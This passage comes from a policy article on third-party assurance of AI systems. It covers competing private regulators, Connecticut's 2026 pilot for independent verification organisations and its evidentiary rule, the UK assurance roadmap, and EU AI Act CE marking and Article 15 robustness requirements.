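Competition lowers the price of meeting the government's target, as Clark and Hadfield intend. But regulator A gets no reward for protecting drones more than four times as well as B. The paper suggests that agencies could publicise good results or give the best regulators temporary exclusive access to part of the market.

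The agency would also need a lot of data to tell B from C. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to see 300,000 flights without a successful attack to be 95% confident that a regulator met the target. Somebody would have to notice the attacks too, and a drone that crashes because an attacker fooled its camera may look like one with an ordinary fault. The design therefore needs the agency to carry out its own attacks.

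Another weakness is that the regulator may both train and test its clients, the same conflict of interest as in TrustArc's certificate.

### Lessons from bonds, aircraft and medical devices

Clark and Hadfield looked at several industries in which governments already rely on private checkers, including credit ratings, where the arrangement went badly wrong. Investors originally paid for ratings to find out which bonds were safe. In the 1930s, US rules began to depend on the ratings, for example by barring banks from buying bonds rated speculative. In the 1970s, the agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer then needed a good rating to sell to banks and pension funds, even if investors learned little from it.

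The government had little control over the credit rating agencies, and the law largely protected them from lawsuits over bad ratings. Clark and Hadfield warn that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They cite research finding that S&P recovered from damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. A legal reward for verified AI could have a similar effect, because developers would want the certificate even if no customer believed it.

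In aviation, safety certification lacked both independence and oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification for the company's aircraft, and two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Independent checkers would have helped, but they would still have needed supervision. One of the agency's inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 people who did certification work for the agency, but reviewed the work of only nine in fiscal year 2014.

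The medical device industry is a more hopeful example. Manufacturers clearly benefit, because a single audit by an approved private auditor can satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Officials watch some of the audits in person. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. According to the paper, it was too early to say whether the audits worked well.

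### From the idea to a state law

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers who chose to be certified would have gained some protection against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. In 2026, Virginia passed a law to study the idea.

Connecticut's legislature first put its pilot in section 33 of SB 5, a broad AI bill, then replaced that version with section 47 of HB 5222, a consumer protection bill. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *List of Bills Passed as of June 6* (2026), both chambers passed HB 5222 on May 5, 2026, and the governor signed it on June 2.

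The table compares the replaced version, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) described it, with the final law.

| | SB 5, section 33 (replaced) | HB 5222, section 47 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| End | June 30, 2030 | March 31, 2031 |
| Terms for each verifier | A memorandum of understanding with the state | Duties written into the law |
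| Verifiers report to | The attorney general | The Department of Consumer Protection |
| State evaluation due | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2028 |

The memorandum would have defined which harms each organisation's programme covered. Under the final law, the organisation must describe them in its application. Developers should read that description, because it determines when their verification counts in court.

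### Who can verify, and what they check

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) calls the approved bodies independent verification organisations. They assess whether AI models follow best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms. An applicant must list the risks it will cover. For each risk it must propose:

- an acceptable level of risk
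- measurable indicators, with a target for each and the data behind the target
- a method for checking whether verified models continue to meet the targets.

The applicant must also explain its audit methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will monitor models, require corrections and withdraw verification.

Connecticut has reversed an important part of Clark and Hadfield's plan. They wanted the government to set the outcome and private bodies to find the best way of reaching it. In Connecticut, each private body proposes its own outcome, and the Department of Consumer Protection decides whether to approve the body. One applicant might propose that a chatbot must resist 99% of 3,000 attacks, and another that it must resist 90% of 300. If the department approved both, a developer with a weak chatbot would have reason to choose the second, whose test is easier to pass.

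Section 47 also does not mention robustness testing. An applicant could build its programme around months of red-teaming or mostly around document review. The department would have to insist on attack tests if it wanted them.

Once approved, an organisation must set minimum auditing standards, share data with the department and report every year. Developers must take part in a way that is "transparent to the public", but the law does not specify whether they have to publish test results or failed attempts. An organisation also needs a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment setting. This leaves less to the developer's own staff than AIUC-1 does, but the law sets no deadline for developers to report a change.

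The rules on conflicts of interest are limited. Applicants must submit policies to protect their independence and avoid conflicts, and the department can remove an organisation that is not an independent third party. But section 47 does not define independence, specify who pays for verification, limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one client, or stop a verifier from selling advice to the developers it checks. Developers will probably choose and pay their verifiers, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform.

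The commissioner who heads the department has broad power to suspend or remove a verifier. The grounds include misleading or ineffective verification, and harm by a verified model that the programme was meant to prevent, if it exposes a serious flaw in the verification methods. This gives verifiers a good reason to be careful, but the threat depends on someone looking for problems. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the law guarantees it no extra money or inspectors. The law also does not specify what happens to a developer's verification if the state removes the verifier that issued it.

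### What verification is worth in court

The law makes verification admissible as evidence but does not give verified developers immunity. Verification is admissible only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that verification.

Suppose an organisation verifies how a chatbot responds to users who mention suicide. If a family sues over a user's suicide, the developer can present the verification. It can't do so in a lawsuit over a house fire caused by the chatbot's bad wiring advice, because the verification did not cover that risk. It also can't use the verification in an enforcement case brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

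These limits mean that the pilot does not reward everything it verifies. A verifier may specialise in data privacy, but a privacy violation often causes no physical injury or damage to property. A developer sued over such a violation could not use the verification, so any reward would have to come from customers or insurers.

A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a correction the verifier required. This exception is awkwardly worded. It states that the evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a developer, but that rule also keeps verification out of the state's enforcement cases, so a literal reading would lift that ban too. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) more sensibly reads the exception to mean that a reckless or dishonest developer cannot use the evidence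 at all.

The rule's practical value is uncertain. American courts often let defendants show that they followed industry practice, so some developers could probably have presented a good outside test as evidence without it. The rule makes this more predictable, but it does not specify how much weight a judge or jury should give the evidence.

### The dispute over liability protection

Supporters of stronger protection say it would reward developers for doing more than the legal minimum. Testing costs money now, while the benefit of avoiding a lawsuit is distant and uncertain. Opponents reply that protection weakens victims' claims and that developers will pick the most lenient verifier.

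In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 10% chance each year of an accident that causes $20 million of harm, and victims win half of their lawsuits. The expected harm is $2 million a year, of which the developer and the victims each bear $1 million. The table shows how different legal effects of verification would change these amounts by making victims less likely to win.

| Effect of verification | Chance that victims win | Developer's yearly saving | Fall in accidents needed to leave victims no worse off |
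|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $0 | None |
| Evidence that a jury can weigh | 40% | $0.2 million | 17% |
| Presumption that the developer was careful | 25% | $0.5 million | 33% |
| Complete defence | 0% | $1 million | 50% |

The supporters are right that a larger reward would attract more developers. If thorough verification costs $400,000 a year, a saving of $500,000 would cover it, while $200,000 would not. But the last column supports the opponents. With a complete defence, verification would have to prevent half of all accidents to keep victims' uncompensated losses from rising above $1 million. If a lenient verifier prevented none, those losses would double.

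Ordinary liability already rewards testing that prevents accidents. With no legal protection, a developer that halved its accidents would save $500,000 a year in payments to victims. Under a complete defence, it would pay victims nothing however many accidents it had, so preventing accidents would not save it any money in damages. The case for protection is therefore strongest where ordinary liability works badly, for example where victims can rarely prove that an AI model caused their injury, so developers don't expect to pay.

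Which verifier a developer chooses also depends on the type of legal protection. If every certificate creates the same presumption, developers have a reason to buy the cheapest, just as they do when customers trust all labels equally. If the certificate is only evidence, the victim's lawyer can tell the jury that a lenient verifier ran just 300 tests, so a strict verifier's certificate may be worth more in court.

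Connecticut's rule is a sensible choice for a pilot because it gives developers a small reward that can grow with the quality of the verification, and it disadvantages victims less than a presumption would. Like the participants in the label experiments, jurors may still give a weak certificate too much credit, especially if they hear that the state approved the verifier. The more likely problem is that few developers will apply, since the reward may not cover the cost of thorough testing.

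### An early evaluation

The Department of Consumer Protection must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 with the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute reports to legislators by January 31, 2029. The evaluation can consider how many companies took part, whether the programmes met their targets and how the pilot affected innovation. It must also review similar laws in other states and, where it would help, recommend legislation for states to recognise one another's schemes. Such recognition could make verification much more valuable, as it did for makers of medical devices.

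The short evaluation period is a problem. When the legislature moved the pilot's start from July to October 2027, it left the evaluation deadline unchanged, so the evaluators have 15 months of the pilot to study instead of 18. In that time, the department has to approve verifiers, who then have to assess models. If 50 verified models each had a 2% chance a year of leading to a lawsuit, the evaluators could expect about one lawsuit, which probably wouldn't reach a verdict by the deadline.

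They will therefore learn very little about the legal reward. They could learn more about the verifiers by counting how many applicants failed and having a second team repeat some of the assessments.

The pilot ends on March 31, 2031, more than two years after the report. Section 47 does not specify whether a developer can still use its verification in a lawsuit after that date. A developer deciding in 2030 whether to pay for verification might reasonably worry that it would be useless by the time a case came to trial.

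### The British plan to improve the verifiers

The British government has focused on the quality of the people who do the checking. In its September 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, it considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It favoured starting with the professionals because the standards needed to judge methods and firms were still immature. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

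A register of qualified professionals would help a company avoid an incompetent tester, but it would not give a developer a reason to hire a strict one, and the roadmap offered no legal reward like Connecticut's. Connecticut offers a reward, but its consumer protection department must judge the methods of up to five organisations while the standards for doing so are still developing.

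## The EU's CE marking for high-risk AI: a mark required by law

Unlike Connecticut, which lets developers decide whether verification is worth the money, the European Union will require the CE mark on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. From December 2027, the EU's 2024 AI Act will require developers to put the mark on each new high-risk system before they sell it in the EU.

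### What the letters mean

The letters CE appear on toys, phone chargers and medical devices across Europe. By adding them, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the EU's legal requirements and takes responsibility for that claim. These products cannot be sold in the EU without the mark, which does not indicate quality beyond those requirements. Makers of many everyday products may check compliance themselves. Riskier products, including many medical devices, must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organization that a national government has designated and reported to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

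The laws behind the mark set broad requirements, and standards bodies fill in the details. For AI, a standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission accepts it, and the law then presumes that a developer who follows it has met the matching requirements. Developers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance in some other way (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

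Software has no physical surface to mark, so the AI Act provides for a digital CE mark that users can easily find through the system's interface. If a notified body assessed the system, its identification number must follow the letters "CE".

### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers uses listed in its Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people remotely by their faces. The second covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as robots that assist surgeons. A general chatbot does not need the CE mark merely because it is powerful. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which do not include the mark.

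The table simplifies the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The developer |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
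| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the developer has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

In the self-assessment described in Annex VI of the AI Act, the developer checks that its quality management system meets the law, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it built the system and will monitor it as the documentation describes. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before the system goes on sale. Singapore's label for household devices requires a laboratory to read the manufacturer's evidence even at its lowest level, so a webcam there gets more outside scrutiny than a hiring tool will get in the EU.

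Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the developer's quality management system and documentation. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the developer's are not good enough. It also carries out periodic audits afterwards. This process checks robustness much better than self-assessment does, but among the uses in Annex III it applies only to biometrics. The Commission can extend it to the other uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take them on.

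Developers normally choose and pay their notified body. The Omnibus makes an exception for some systems that need outside assessment, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. For these, the Commission appoints a notified body to act on its behalf and can dismiss it for poor work. The developer still pays but, as in the Gujarat reform, can't pick a lenient assessor.

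### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with accidental errors and changes, such as slightly different images from a hospital's new X-ray machine. Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, and the article lists several, including corrupted training data, inputs designed to mislead the model and attempts to extract confidential information. Nolte and colleagues would also put jailbreaks under cybersecurity, so red-teaming would mainly serve the cybersecurity requirement.

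Nolte and colleagues found that Article 15 leaves a lot open, starting with how robust a system has to be. One paragraph requires an "appropriate" level, and another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents. Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as explaining the first. Against attacks, systems need only be "resilient", which suggests a slightly lower standard, perhaps because developers have less control over attackers. Article 15 does not set a number of tests or a pass mark. Under the Act's rules on risk management, developers choose their own metrics and thresholds before they test.

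That choice can hide a serious weakness. Researchers often measure robustness by how far a system's accuracy falls when conditions change. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants, 50 of them suitable, first with CVs in the usual layout and then in an unfamiliar one.

| | Usual layout | Unfamiliar layout |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants accepted | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Unsuitable applicants accepted | 45 of 950 | 20 of 950 |
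| Correct decisions | 95% | 95% |
| Share of suitable applicants found | 90% | 40% |

A developer who reports only the share of correct decisions can call the tool perfectly robust, although it now misses most of the suitable applicants.

Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but only technical ones for cybersecurity, although other EU cybersecurity laws require both. It also requires developers to address "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning, and the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. The article's rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its later inputs, covers only systems that keep learning after release, though systems that stop learning can also have feedback loops.

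An article that covers both exam-marking software and surgical robots has to be somewhat vague. Nolte and colleagues want harmonised standards and Commission guidelines to settle most of these points. Until then, the developer of a hiring tool decides what "appropriate" means and judges whether its own product meets that definition.

### Where things stand in December 2026

None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the start for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Machinery will follow its own law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2, 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities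 and assessment systems.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). When the timeline was last updated, on October 21, 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared and the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). Developers can follow an official standard for their procedures but not yet for the robustness of their products.

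AI developers can help write the standards that will largely determine how much testing they have to do. On November 27, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

The missing standards also affect who assesses AI systems. If they are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued substitute specifications, every new biometric system will need to be assessed by a notified body. The Omnibus gives no count of the notified bodies designated for AI, but several of its provisions are meant to increase the supply. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can use a single application where the law on those products allows it. Under certain conditions, they can also assess the AI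 in those products before they are separately designated, but they must apply for that designation by late January 2028.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements until their developers significantly change the design, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if unchanged. This exemption gives developers an incentive to leave weaknesses in old systems. For example, a developer who redesigns a hiring tool to make it more robust may then have to meet all the new requirements to keep selling it.

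### Why the mark does not reward extra testing

Once the duties apply, every new high-risk system legally on sale will carry the CE mark. Suppose regulators accept a failure rate below 1% for hiring tools. One developer spends €3,000 on 300 tests without a failure, the number needed to support that claim, and another spends €300,000 on 30,000 tests. Both get the CE mark. In Spence's terms, the mark can separate legal products from illegal ones, but it can't show which of the legal ones is better, so the second developer has to recover the extra €297,000 some other way.

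In its 2021 impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the Commission accepted that a business would have to make sure its product works anyway. It wanted legal requirements, however, "so that substandard operators need to improve their procedures". This can also help careful developers. If one spends €400,000 on testing and sells to 1,000 customers, it must recover €400 from each. A rival with as many customers that tests nothing can charge €400 less, and customers can't see why. If the law makes the rival spend €300,000 on testing, the difference shrinks to €100.

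I find this reply convincing only where somebody enforces the law.

The largest fine for breaking these requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2% chance of a €15 million fine cancels out the €300,000 a large company would save by skipping the tests. Small firms face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000, and the fine alone would not deter it even if it were sure to be caught. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would hurt a start-up much more. But they have to find the problem first, and for most uses no outsider will have looked at the system before its release.

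A legal minimum also leaves room for voluntary grades. Every new car in Europe must meet safety laws, but manufacturers still compete for Euro NCAP's stars. A voluntary certificate such as TÜV Austria's could create similar competition in AI if it stated how far a system exceeded the minimum. The AI Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested. A company choosing between two hiring tools would learn more from those instructions than from the mark, though the figures will be hard to compare if the developers chose different metrics.

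### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission puts the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. That looks low for a developer who has done little testing. At €10 a test, €40,400 would pay for about 4,000 tests and leave nothing for documentation or expert attackers. The estimate may leave out much of the testing, because it counts only extra costs and the Commission assumed developers would check their products anyway.

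The cost falls more heavily on small companies. €40,400 is 20% of a year's revenue for a start-up that sells €200,000 worth of software, and 0.2% for a company that sells €20 million worth. The start-up may also have to repeat the assessment, because a substantial modification requires a new one.

The Omnibus eases some requirements for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees, and extends some of this relief to "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750. Both groups can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Both can also scale their quality management systems to their size, and independent small and medium-sized firms can simplify parts of these systems further. The lower cap on fines now covers small mid-caps too. The original Act already required notified bodies to consider a small developer's size when setting fees.

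Most of this relief reduces paperwork. Article 15 applies equally to firms of ten people and ten thousand, and 3,000 tests cost both the same. Lowering the requirement for small firms would be a poor solution, because a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whatever the size of the firm that made the software.

Small developers who build on somebody else's model may also not know its weaknesses. Under the Omnibus, if a developer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide, with an exception for some free and open-source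 tools.

The CE mark will probably favour large developers, who can spread the fixed costs over more sales. The advantage should be modest for hiring or credit software, where developers assess their own systems, and greater in biometrics, where a start-up may have to pay a notified body and wait for one to become available. Small firms would gain more from cheaper testing than from shorter forms. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2, 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties begin. Developers can use these sandboxes to test systems under an authority's supervision before release.
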